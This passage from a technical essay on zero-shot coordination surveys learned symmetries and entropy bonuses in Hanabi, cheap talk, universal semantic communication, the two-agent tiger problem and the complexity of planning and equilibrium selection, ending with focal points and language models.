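Since 2021, some researchers have looked for a larger set of symmetries, so that other-play prepares agents for more of the policies a stranger might have learned. *Expected Return Symmetries* defines a relabelling of actions and observations as a symmetry if it turns every policy that is best in self-play into another such policy. The relabelling may change the rules of the game, as long as the total score stays the same. The definition covers only policies that take every action with some probability and better actions with higher probability. Otherwise a relabelling could scramble what the agents do in situations they never reach.

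Suppose two players earn 1 point at once if they match on the first of two actions, and earn the same point a round later if they match on the second. Swapping the actions is an expected return symmetry but not a symmetry of the game, because it changes when the point arrives. Under ordinary other-play, each designer's agents settle on one action, and two designers' agents may settle on different ones. Other-play with the larger set of expected return symmetries treats the actions as equivalent, so the agents can match at most half the time. If both designers thought of taking the point early, their agents would always match.

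In larger games the method can help a lot. It learns the symmetries from play, so the designer doesn't have to list them. In the experiment with the card game Hanabi, each designer trained six policies by self-play and froze them. For each of 64 randomly chosen swaps of two actions, the designer trained a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still scored well. The designer kept the 11 relabellings that worked best and used them in other-play. Each of the populations below had five agents.

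| Training method in two-player Hanabi | Average self-play score | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-play with all 120 symmetries of the game | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The 11 learned symmetries were therefore far more useful than the 120 that the rules of the game provide. A test in the cooking game Overcooked V2 was less convincing. The cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81, so the gap between them almost closed mainly because the agents became much worse with their own training partners.

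The method also recovered the right answer in a two-round game with three levers. All five designers found exactly the six reorderings of the levers, and the best policy under these is the one Crawford and Haller recommend. But the researchers acknowledge that the method fails with two levers. Every relabelling they consider applies to the whole game, and none turns "repeat" into "switch".

### Training that ends in the same place

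Forkel and colleagues change the training instead of searching for symmetries. They use the large entropy bonus that closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. They prove that every cooperative game of the kind considered here has a threshold for this bonus above which training always ends at the same joint policy, wherever it starts, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The theorem assumes that the agent stores a separate set of probabilities for every situation and that training follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the proof also covered ordinary training, with its finite steps and noisy estimates, but they found a mistake in that part and now present it as a conjecture.

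The theorem applies to the two-round lever game, but the result is disappointing. At the end point of training, the odds of one action over another depend on the difference in their values divided by the size of the bonus. If Bob repeats after a match with probability *r*, repeating is worth 2*r* − 1 to Alice and switching is worth 1 − 2*r*. With a bonus of size *b*, she therefore repeats with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(4*r* − 2)/*b*)), and Bob's probability depends on hers in the same way. When *b* is below 1, the two equations have three solutions: one close to "repeat", one close to "switch", and one where both players toss coins. When *b* is above 1, only the coin toss remains. All training runs then reach the same policy, but the players ignore their first match and average 0 instead of 0.5. Pairs also average 0 when each designer learns one of the two rules, "repeat" or "switch", at random.

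In larger games, Forkel and colleagues reduce such losses by making each agent always take its most probable action after training. The bonus can then keep the agents' choices fairly random during training without harming their play afterward. With this approach, a larger bonus raised cross-play scores in Hanabi from 3.57 to 24.28 with three players and from 0.32 to 21.27 with five. With two players, the average cross-play score was 24.45, beating the previous record of 24.30 set by a method designed specifically for coordination.

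The researchers also give examples where a large bonus can't work. In one game, two players earn 3 for matching on either of two actions and 2 for matching on a third. A large bonus leads the agents to prefer the first two actions, and they earn 1.5 on average. The best policy for strangers is for both to choose the third and earn 2. In the game with the cat and the dog, training found the best policy for strangers when the penalty for removing the wall was 3 points. When the penalty was 8, Alice learned to end the game and take 1 point, though removing the wall would have left the pair with 2. The bonus kept Bob's guesses too random for her to rely on him even when he could see the animal. In the card game Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play.

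These results also show how hard it is to separate an idea from the details of its implementation. There are two standard ways to reward agents for staying random. Programmers can add the bonus to each decision separately, as the theorem requires, or they can count the randomness of later decisions as part of the reward for earlier ones. Forkel and colleagues construct a game in which the second method leaves two incompatible end points however large the bonus is. In that game, matching on one of the two best actions leads to an extra round with ten meaningless options, so the agents are also rewarded for the randomness that round allows.

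The size of the bonus matters as well. Policies trained with different bonuses coordinated almost perfectly in two-player Hanabi when the bonuses were large and close together. Agents whose networks had no memory needed a much larger bonus than agents whose networks had memory. Two designers who agreed only to use "a large bonus" might therefore choose sizes too far apart for their agents to coordinate.

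Even a routine training parameter can decide the result, such as the one, running from 0 to 1, that controls how far the agents rely on their own estimates of future reward. With a bonus of 0.05, the average cross-play score was 7.94 when this parameter was 0.5, 16.18 when it was 0.8, and 24.48 when it was 0.9. The self-play scores were all between 24.43 and 24.51, so a designer who looked only at self-play would not have noticed the difference. Each average comes from just four training runs, and the lower two cross-play averages are very uncertain. Two sets of four runs with a bonus of 0.01 and apparently identical settings averaged 15.45 and 22.78.

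### Changing the program as well as the seed

The August 2026 study by Wolski and colleagues comes closest to testing the revised problem directly. They compared 22 variants of other-play in Yokai. They began with three types of network and two sizes of entropy bonus, then varied details that earlier research had found to affect training, including the parameter for future-reward estimates, the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights, the number of layers and the discount on later rewards. They trained eight agents per variant, 176 in all, and discarded variants that scored below 5 in self-play, including all those without memory.

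The changes made no detectable difference to cross-play. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average score were 4.61 to 5.17 within variants and 4.75 to 4.94 between them. If the changes had pushed the variants towards different conventions, scores would have been clearly lower between variants than within them. For example, if one program for the two-round lever game always learned to repeat and another always learned to switch, the average would be 0.5 within programs and −0.5 between them.

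However, the comparison can't detect a tie that every program breaks at random. If each program for the two-round game learned to repeat half the time, the average would be 0 both within and between programs. Equal scores mean that changing the program causes no failures beyond those that changing the seed already causes. The study also covers only one game and one underlying training algorithm. A single team wrote all the variants, so they all used the same interpretation of other-play and the same symmetries.

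Wolski and colleagues took their list of details from earlier work on what affects the training of agents, so their study doesn't show where an idea ends and a detail begins. The other two studies don't either, since the learned symmetries still leave the two-lever tie in place and the entropy results make the answer depend on the game. One could define a detail as anything designers can vary without lowering cross-play. By that standard, the exact size of a large entropy bonus is a detail in two-player Hanabi, and the parameter for future-reward estimates is a detail in the Yokai experiment but apparently not in Hanabi. But a designer would have to run the experiment for each game to find out what designers need to agree on, and the revised problem requires ideas that work in games they have not seen.

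*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that methods such as other-play and high entropy all try to recover coordination by suppressing arbitrary conventions. It proposes that agents also use shared attention as a signal during play, since this can still help when there is no symmetry left to exploit. In the two-round lever game, two players who both noticed they were looking at the same lever would have a reason to pull it that doesn't depend on their designers' choice of tie-break, though they would still have to agree that looking at a lever means pulling it.

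## Two strangers with a message channel but no shared language

In the lever game, letting Alice and Bob talk before they pull works well if they already share a language. Words, like looks, need an agreed meaning, so without a shared language, talking helps only if they can also see how their attempts turn out and have time to use what they learn.

### Talk between people who share a language

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a small town. Eating together is worth 3 to each of them at any of three restaurants and 1 at the railway station. Eating alone is worth 0 at a restaurant and −2 at the station.

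If they can't talk and the good eateries look alike, choosing one of the three at random earns 3 × 1/3 = 1 on average, no better than the station. But if Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2", both can get 3. Roberto has good reason to believe her, because she wants him to believe it only if it is true, and once she thinks he does, going there is her best choice.

Even so, there is always an equilibrium in which messages have no effect. If Roberto ignores Susan's messages, she gains nothing by choosing them carefully and may as well send random ones, and if they are random, he gains nothing by paying attention to them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and by the same reasoning, every game that begins with cheap talk has one.

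Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language will not babble in a case like this one. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. On this view, a listener may doubt a message but will understand it. Alice and Bob have no reason to lie to each other, but they have no words in common.

Talk has limits even with a common language. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) models two firms that each decide whether to enter a market with room for only one. Each would rather be the one that enters, but both do badly if they make the same choice. Before deciding, they announce their plans simultaneously, in one or more rounds. Farrell assumes that they treat the first compatible pair of announcements as an agreement, and that neither firm has a special role.

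Crawford (2008), in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, restates the results for a game in which coordinating gives one player *a* and the other 1. Without talk, the players coordinate with probability 2*a*/(1 + *a*)². With one round of talk, the probability is 2(*a* + *a*² + *a*³)/[(1 + *a*²)(1 + *a*)²], and with unlimited rounds it is 2/(1 + *a*).

| Larger prize (*a*) | No talk | One round | Unlimited rounds |
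|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 44% | 62% | 67% |
| 3 | 38% | 49% | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 18% | 18% |

When the prizes are equal, each round of talk works like a free pull in the game with two identical levers. The players keep announcing at random until their announcements are compatible. When the prizes differ, each player tends to claim the larger one. With *a* = 2 and a single round, each claims it 80 per cent of the time. The more rounds remain, the less a failed round lowers their expected payoffs, so they claim the larger prize even more often. With unlimited rounds, each player's expected payoff is 1, the same as from conceding the larger prize at the start.

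*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) reviews laboratory games of this kind. Pairs coordinated 41 per cent of the time without talk, 55 per cent when both players announced once, and 63 per cent when they had several rounds. When only one player could speak, the rate was 95 per cent, almost always on the speaker's favourite outcome. In that case the experimenter had already chosen who would lead, which two players in identical positions can't do by themselves.

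All of this relies on announcements having a literal meaning, as do theories that don't assume equilibrium. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling model players who differ in how many steps ahead they reason. In their model, talk always leads two players with fully shared interests to the best outcome if both reason at least two steps ahead. But the simplest players announce their actions truthfully, and every other player's reasoning builds on this.

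### Messages that cannot name a lever

Suppose Alice and Bob can exchange as many messages as they like before each pulls one of *N* identical levers, and that every symbol arrives intact, so a 7 sent by Alice reaches Bob as a 7. The 1/*N* bound still holds, because nothing they send can depend on how each program numbered the levers. They may agree on "number 7" and still mean different levers.

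Sharing names for the levers isn't enough if the signals have no agreed meaning. Suppose both players number ten levers the same way, and Alice picks one at random and turns on one of ten lights to tell Bob which. If Bob sees the lights in a scrambled order and doesn't know how they were scrambled, he finds her lever one time in ten. To name a lever, they need to agree both on what the signals are and on which lever each one stands for. Programs that start with a common language, such as language models, can skip this step.

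Random messages can help two players decide who should lead, but only if both interpret them by the same rule. After a mismatch on two levers, one player has to stay while the other switches. Each could send a random number between 1 and 1,000, and the player with the larger number could stay. If both use this rule, they match 999 times in 1,000. But a rule that the player with the smaller number stays works just as well, and the players have no more basis for choosing between these rules than between the levers. If Alice uses one rule and Bob the other, either both stay or both switch, so they never match. They would have had an even chance if each had tossed a coin to decide whether to switch.

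Two strangers can make progress if they see what happens after each message. Suppose one of ten levers, chosen at random, is live in each round, and only Alice knows which. She always uses the same signal for the same lever, and a different one for each, but Bob doesn't know which signal means which lever, so there are 3,628,800 possible codes. If Bob sees the live lever after every round, he learns each signal the first time he sees it, and he learns all ten after about 29 rounds on average. If he finds out only whether his guess was right, he needs up to nine wrong guesses to learn his first signal, and 4.5 on average.

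Alice has to keep her code fixed while Bob learns it. If each adopts the other's code after a miss, they swap codes and miss again. People seem to manage to settle on a code reasonably well. Crawford's survey describes experiments in which the researchers scrambled the labels on messages to remove any common language. Players whose interests were close usually developed informative signals anyway, but they took longer than players who started with a common language.

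### Trying every interpretation

Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal semantic communication I*, asked whether a computer could get useful help from another without knowing anything about the other's language. In their setting, Alice is an ordinary computer with a problem too hard for her, and Bob is powerful enough to solve it, but she doesn't know how to put a question to him or read his replies.

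They assume that Bob is helpful, meaning that some efficient program could get the answers from him, whatever messages he has received before. Alice doesn't know which program it is, but she can go through all possible programs. Each one is a guess about Bob's language, because it turns her question into messages and his replies into an answer. She runs each program for a limited time, moves on to the next, and later returns to the earlier ones with a longer limit, so no program can hold her up forever.

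Alice has to recognise a right answer to know when to stop. If she wants the factors of 8,633 and a program translates Bob's reply as "89 and 97", she can check the answer by multiplying them. She could do the same for a number hundreds of digits long, even though she couldn't find its factors herself. When the answer is only yes or no, she can question Bob through the same program, using a technique called an interactive proof that exposes a false answer with very high probability. This works for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. For harder problems, Alice can't check what she is told, and no universal method exists.

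*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) extends the idea to other goals, as long as the two sides' goals are compatible and a player can verify success. Juba and Sudan call the ability to tell whether the conversation is working "sensing". In *Compatibility among Diversity*, Juba concludes that devices need a form of sensing to work with a diverse population of independently designed partners.

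A strategy this general can be very slow. Suppose Bob answers questions in plain English, but only after he receives a password of *k* bits, and ignores everything else. He still counts as helpful, since a program that contains the password would succeed. But every wrong password produces the same silence, so Alice learns from each failure only that this password was wrong. She may need 2^*k* attempts, and will need about half as many on average. With *k* = 20, that is up to 1,048,576 attempts, or 12 days at one per second. With *k* = 40, it is up to about 35,000 years. No better search method can avoid this, because the delay comes from Bob's password requirement.

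For any one Bob, the number of wrong programs Alice must try is fixed, however large her problem is. Her method is therefore efficient in the mathematical sense, even if that number is astronomical. Later work in the same theory reduces the delay by assuming that Bob's designers built him to work quickly with a typical user. Alice can then try likely languages first, but this works only if she and the designers have similar ideas of what is typical.

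Loftin and Oliehoek's proof that nobody can learn to cooperate with every forgiving partner doesn't contradict this result, because their Bob could demand ever longer stretches of patience. A helpful Bob must answer the right program within a limited time, whatever came before, which makes him similar to the partners they call flexible.

Juba and Sudan's method also doesn't guarantee that the two will understand each other. Alice ends up with a program that extracts answers, and Bob needn't change. If he isn't helpful, she won't accept a false answer, except with very small probability, but she may search forever. If he is also trying out interpretations of her, his behavior no longer stays fixed while she interprets it. If they get only one pull on identical levers, she can't test anything first.

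### Agents that learn each other's messages during a task

In 2007, Claudia Goldman, Martin Allen and Shlomo Zilberstein studied agents that have to learn a language while doing another task. Treutlein and colleagues describe this work as an early approach to coordination without joint training. The agents act in a Dec-POMDP and can send each other cheap-talk messages, but can't agree on strategies beforehand. They learn to interpret one another's messages, then use them to report what they have seen and to suggest actions.

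Each agent assigns probabilities to possible translations of the other's messages and updates them as it observes what happens. Suppose Bob thinks a signal from Alice is equally likely to mean "the left valve is open" or "the right valve is open". He acts on one reading and sees an outcome that occurs 80 per cent of the time if the reading is right and 20 per cent of the time if it is wrong. After three such outcomes in a row, he is 98.5 per cent sure of that reading.

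Goldman and her colleagues worked out which properties a task must have for this kind of learning to succeed. In essence, what happens after a message must provide evidence of what the message meant. They found that computing the best behaviour is often intractable, but that agents with different languages can still come to coordinate over time.

This requires far less searching than Juba and Sudan's method, because the agents know what kinds of things their partners might want to say. A translation matches a limited set of messages to a limited set of observations and actions, whereas Juba and Sudan's Alice has to consider every program. But the designers built this learning rule into the agents. Treutlein and colleagues see zero-shot coordination as an attempt to have agents learn similarly robust strategies without anyone specifying them.

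### A free signal and a costly one

Hu et al. introduced the cat-and-dog game in 2021 to contrast a free signal that needs interpreting (the light) with a costly one that doesn't (removing the wall). When economists speak of costly signals, they usually mean that the cost itself is informative. In this game, Alice accepts the cost in order to show Bob the evidence, and the cost itself isn't informative.

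Let *c* be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he guesses, the pair's expected score is 10*c* − 10(1 − *c*) = 20*c* − 10 points. Declining earns half a point, so he should guess only if *c* is above 0.525. Removing the wall always earns 5 points, so Alice should use the light only if *c* is above 0.75. For strangers who are equally likely to hold either code, *c* is 0.5, so Bob should decline and the light earns them half a point.

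Off-belief learning, a training method proposed by Hu and his co-authors, leads agents to the same choice. Each agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had made them at random. A random partner would switch on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light. But when the wall is gone, he sees the animal whatever the reason for its removal. This keeps agents from inventing private codes, even when using the light as a code would have earned a higher score.

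The light can become the better choice when there is more than one game. Suppose Alice and Bob play twice and Bob always finds out afterwards what the animal was. In the first game, Alice switches on the light for a cat, and Bob declines to guess, takes half a point, and then learns that it was a cat. If Alice keeps to her code and he expects her to, they earn 10 in the second game, for a total of 10.5, compared with 10 for removing the wall both times. Over ten games, using the light earns 90.5 and removing the wall earns 50. Declining to guess in the first game also avoids the problem of both players adapting, because Bob has not committed to a reading that Alice might try to copy.

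The channel therefore helps strangers only if they already agree on what some messages mean, or if they get feedback and can use the channel in at least one more game. If they play once and share no code, Alice should remove the wall.

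## The two-agent tiger problem and the cost of computing a good policy

In the game with the cat and the dog, anyone can work out by hand the best policy for playing with a stranger. Other-play and similar methods assume that designers can also find the best policy in much larger games. If they can't, two strangers may fail to coordinate even though they agree on exactly what makes a policy best.

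### Two doors and a tiger

In 2003, Nair, Tambe and colleagues adapted a well-known single-agent puzzle for two agents in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*. Alice and Bob stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and riches are behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. In each round, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, and neither learns what the other heard. If either opens a door, that round's sounds mean nothing and the tiger moves to a random door. The two always share one payoff:

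| What the agents do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both open the door to the riches | 20 |
| One opens the door to the riches, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Acting on a single sound is a bad idea. Each agent would choose the right door 85 per cent of the time, but they would open different doors 25.5 per cent of the time, and the average reward would be −12.2 per round.

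With three rounds, a sensible plan is for each agent to listen twice, then open the opposite door if both sounds came from the same side and listen again otherwise. In the third round, each agent opens the door to the riches with probability 0.7225, opens the tiger's door with probability 0.0225 and listens with probability 0.255. That round averages 9.19 points and the first two lose 4, so the plan averages 5.19 in total, which no three-round plan exceeds. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses a plan that differs only after mixed sounds, when each agent opens a door at random. With the payoffs above, that change lowers the average total to −16.2.

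The better plan treats the two doors alike and the two agents alike, so strangers who both found it would do as well as partners who had trained together. To find it by brute force, a planner has to check every rule an agent could follow. Over three rounds, an agent can be in 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, depending on what it has heard, and it has three actions in each.

| Rounds | Situations per agent | Plans per agent | Joint plans |
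|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10^14 | about 4 × 10^29 |

A computer that scored a million joint plans a second would need 5 seconds for three rounds, six and a half years for four, and about 10^16 years for five.

### Why separate information makes planning hard

Cleverer methods avoid checking every plan, but no method is fast in every case. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proves that it is NEXP-complete to decide whether any joint plan for a given Dec-POMDP with two or more agents reaches a given score within a given number of rounds.

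NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, which may grow like 2^*n* with the length *n* of the problem's description. A NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Here the proposed solution is a joint plan, which can take exponentially long to write out. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this problem has none either. That conclusion does not depend on whether P equals NP, which was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

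Bernstein and colleagues thought the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time, as brute force does, but nobody has proved this. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard such searches are. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, describes a resulting general method for finding checkable solutions slightly faster than brute force. The method saves so little time that planning for two agents with it would still take doubly exponential time.

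Bernstein and colleagues' proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is whether square tiles can cover a huge grid when only certain types may sit next to each other. In the game, chance picks two squares of the grid and shows one to Alice and the other to Bob. Each then names a tile type. They lose a point if their squares are the same but their tiles differ, if their squares are neighbours but their tiles don't fit, or if the tile for the corner is wrong. Since neither knows which square the other has, they can be sure of losing nothing only if they share a valid tiling of the whole grid. Chance can pick the squares one binary digit at a time, so a game of about 40 steps covers a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, or more than a million squares.

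If Alice and Bob could see each other's squares, they would only need two tiles that suit that pair of squares, and they could choose new tiles each time. So the difficulty comes from their separate information. Two agents who always know the same things are equivalent to one agent who chooses both actions. Planning for that agent is PSPACE-complete if part of the situation is hidden from it. If it sees everything, planning is P-complete, which is much easier. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need exponential time.

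Agents also score lower in the tiger problem itself when they can't share what they hear. In a two-round game, agents who share can listen once, open a door if their sounds agree, and otherwise listen again, which earns 10.8 points on average. Without sharing, their best policy is to listen twice, which loses 4 points.

Some kinds of structure make the problem easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) reports that planning is NP-complete rather than NEXP-complete if the two agents together see everything and neither agent's actions affect the other's part of the situation or what the other observes. Bernstein and colleagues proved that if the agents only meet the first condition, the problem remains NEXP-complete for three or more agents.

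### Replying to a partner whose rule is known

These results are about a planner who designs both agents, whereas someone who must coordinate with a stranger designs only one. Nair and colleagues point out that if Bob's rule is fixed and Alice knows it, she has an ordinary single-agent problem with a hidden state. The hidden state includes the tiger's position and everything Bob has heard, because what he has heard determines what he does next.

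Suppose Bob follows the three-round plan and Alice has heard the tiger on the left twice. She puts the probability that it is there at 0.97. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 11.1 and listening has one of 3.7, so she should open it. If she has heard the tiger once on each side, opening either door has an expected reward of −42.3, and she should listen. So in the third round, Alice's best reply to Bob's rule is to follow the same rule.

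If Bob could be any of ten known types, his type is one more fact hidden from Alice. Before the third round, she must track 2 positions, 4 possible pairs of sounds and 10 types, or 80 combinations. This is still a single-agent planning problem, so over a limited number of rounds it stays in PSPACE as long as each of Bob's rules has a short description. Over unlimited rounds, even single-agent planning with a hidden state is undecidable, meaning no program can settle every case.

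In the worst case, therefore, an ad hoc agent that receives a list of possible partners has an easier problem than designers who must first find the best joint policy. Other-play doesn't avoid that search, because in a game without symmetries it has nothing to relabel and just looks for the best joint policy.

### Partners with no computable best response

In infinitely repeated games, some partners follow strategies that a computer can easily carry out, but no computer can play the best response to them. Zame and Nachbar (1996) proved in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that such partners exist in a large class of games where players value later rounds less, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

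It is possible to build one for the lever game in which a match on A earns 2 points and a match on B earns 1. Bob starts by pulling A in every round and treats rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on as tests. He also has a numbered list of all computer programs. If Alice's pull in the *n*th test is the lever that program *n* outputs when given *n*, he switches to B forever. He runs the programs a little further in each round, so he never needs much computing power, though he may take a very long time to detect a match.

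Suppose Alice's pulls come from a computer program that doesn't use randomness. As long as Bob pulls A, her pulls follow a fixed sequence, so some program on the list, when given *n*, outputs her pull in the *n*th test. If that is program 5,000, she pulls the lever it outputs in the 5,000th test, in round 25 million, and fails. Once Bob notices, she can earn no more than 1 point a round. If Alice knew what every program would output, she could always pull the other lever in the tests. She would then average 2 points a round, because the tests become so rare that mismatches in them don't affect the long-run average.

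Loftin and Oliehoek built a different Bob to defeat each Alice, but this single Bob defeats every Alice that is a program of this kind. Such failures don't depend on Bob never forgiving. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (1994), Fortnow and Whang found a partner for the Prisoner's Dilemma who computes each move in polynomial time and to whom a best response exists. Yet no computable strategy gets close to the best long-run average payoff against him, even when compared only with strategies that make the same opening moves.

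These constructions work because Bob can raise or lower the most that Alice could earn. With two identical levers he can't, since she can earn 1 point by predicting whichever lever he pulls. Fortnow and Whang proved that in games of this type one computable strategy does as well as possible, in the long run, against every partner whose moves take polynomial time. Alice can go through a list of all such partners and respond to the first one that fits what she has seen. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the real one, so she makes finitely many mistakes.

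Whether the levers pay the same also affects how long she needs. Fortnow and Whang found a strategy that takes only a polynomial number of rounds against a partner with a small fixed memory when the levers are identical. When the payoffs differ, she may need exponentially many rounds, because Bob can withhold the better lever until she happens to play a secret sequence.

### Agreeing on one solution

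Strangers also have to choose the same solution, which adds to the computation. In one example from Tewolde and colleagues, two players each choose to yield or to insist. If both yield, they get nothing. If only one yields, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If both insist, each loses 10. The two outcomes in which exactly one player yields are equilibria. If each player's software finds the equilibrium that is best for its owner, both players insist. If both programs instead look for an equilibrium that treats the players alike, each player yields with probability 0.9 and loses 0.1 points on average.

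A designer who requires solutions to respect a game's symmetries first has to find those symmetries. Tewolde and colleagues showed that this is as hard as finding the symmetries of a network. Even in two-player games with a shared payoff, the task is equivalent to graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Any network can be turned into a game in which each action is a node and the payoff depends on whether the players pick the same node, neighbouring nodes or unconnected ones. The game's symmetries then match the network's.

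Graph isomorphism has no known polynomial-time solution and has not been proved NP-complete (Xiao, Besançon and colleagues, *Graph Isomorphism*, 2025). László Babai's general algorithm is only slightly slower than polynomial, and Neuen (2026), in *Graph Isomorphism and Beyond*, lists many types of graph that have polynomial-time methods. For tasks like the tiger problem, a bigger obstacle is the size of the payoff table, which for four rounds has more than 14 million rows and as many columns. Instead of searching the table for symmetries, the designer can read the obvious ones from the rules, which are swapping the doors along with the sounds and swapping the agents.

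Knowing the symmetries doesn't make a solution easy to find. If two players share a payoff, one pass through the payoff table finds their best pair of actions. If they must also treat symmetric options alike, even finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as the problems that gradient descent solves in general. Gradient descent always reaches an answer, but it may take exponentially many steps. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that this applies even to symmetric games with two players. The task becomes easy when the symmetries leave only a few distinct kinds of action. In Tewolde and colleagues' game with four colours, the players choose only the probability *r* of picking red, to maximise 10*r*² + 4(1 − *r*)².

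A game can have several equilibria that respect its symmetries, so designers may also want a rule that selects one. Harsanyi and Selten's theory uses the tracing procedure, which starts with an artificial game where each player responds to an initial belief about the other. The procedure gradually changes this game into the real one and tracks the equilibrium as it changes. In the lever game that pays 2 for A and 1 for B, if each player initially believes the other will pull B with probability 0.75, both start and end on B. If each initially believes A and B are equally likely, both end on A.

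Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding the equilibrium the tracing procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. Finding any equilibrium at all is thought to be easier. Both problems resemble searches through an enormous maze of one-way paths that never branch or merge, in which a player can look up only the next and previous steps. The player starts at the beginning of one path. Finding any equilibrium corresponds to finding any other endpoint in the maze, while finding the one the tracing procedure selects corresponds to finding the end of the starting path, which may be exponentially long. It is quick to check that a proposed pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but there appears to be no quick way to check that it lies at the end of the right path.

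In September 2026, Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues studied a weaker selection rule in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*. In most two-player games, each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the rule allows only those with +1. In the maze, this means finding where a path ends, because finding where one begins no longer counts. This is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of either index, and may be harder. The rule doesn't help with two identical levers. Both pulling A and both pulling B have index +1, so the rule doesn't distinguish between them. It also excludes the equilibrium in which each player tosses a coin, the only one available to players who have no shared names for the levers.

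### Solvers that stop short of the best plan

Worst-case results show that some games are hard, but the games people care about may not be among them. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems. The tiger problem is similar. Nair and colleagues' local search starts from a random pair of plans and alternately replaces each agent's plan with the best response to the other's until neither changes. With an efficient way of computing best responses, the search took 30 seconds on a 2003 computer for a seven-round game, which has about 10^121 joint plans.

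However, local search can stop before it finds the best plan. In a variant of the problem, Nair and colleagues removed the penalty when both agents open the right-hand door and the tiger is behind it. With two rounds, the only best plan is to ignore the sounds and open the right-hand door together both times, which earns 20 on average. A plan that starts with both agents listening can earn at most 18. But local search can get stuck on always listening, which loses 4 points over the two rounds. If one agent always listens, the other can do no better than listen too, at −2 a round, because opening a door alone averages −46 without information and −7.5 after one sound. Nair and colleagues report that their search sometimes ended at a plan worse than the best one.

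Now suppose Alice's solver stops at "always listen" and Bob's finds the best plan. Bob opens the right-hand door in each round while Alice listens, and they average −92 over the two rounds, far worse than if both solvers had stopped at "always listen".

Running the search several times from different starting points helps. If each run has an even chance of finding the best plan and each designer keeps the best of ten runs, they end up with different plans about one time in 500. In a larger problem, though, the chance per run may be tiny, and neither designer can tell whether a better plan exists than the one they found. Nair and colleagues observe that they don't face the question of which local optimum to choose because one planner designs both agents, but strangers have no shared planner.

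Near-ties cause the same trouble even when every solver is close to optimal. With the three colours that pay 11.9, 12 and 12.1, a solver that accepts anything within 2 per cent of the best may choose any of them. If two such solvers choose among the three at random, they do no better on average than if the colours paid the same, and they would have done better choosing red. A shared flaw would do less harm, since two copies of a solver that always chooses the 11.9 colour earn 11.9.

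## Language models asked to choose the same answer

Two solvers that search separately for a good plan may stop at different ones. Stronger solvers would both reach a best plan, but if several plans tie, they would still have to choose the same one. People often manage this with strangers. Language models can be used to test whether other able reasoners do too, because they can play a new game from a written description without having trained with their partner.

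### People and focal points

In the 1950s, Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association's *Testing one of the Nobel laureate's biggest ideas*, many of his students would have waited under the clock at Grand Central at noon. Meeting there was no better than meeting anywhere else, but the clock was a focal point because each person could expect the other to choose it.

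The clock stood out to respondents because they shared a background. Schelling told Region Focus (2005) that many of them were students in New England, where most men and most women attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, and their trains all went to Grand Central. Students he asked decades later almost never gave that answer.

The effect can also be small. Schelling asked two groups of 22 people to name heads or tails, with a prize for giving the same answer as a partner. Sixteen people in one group and fifteen in the other said heads. A person from one group would match a person from the other 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed coins.

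Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, repeated Schelling's questions under controlled conditions and paid people for matching. In 2010 they published another experiment with Nicholas Bardsley. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses that experiment as a human baseline. About 50 people took part in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 multiple-choice questions for each city. Participants were told to pick an option, to guess what someone else had picked, or to coordinate with a partner.

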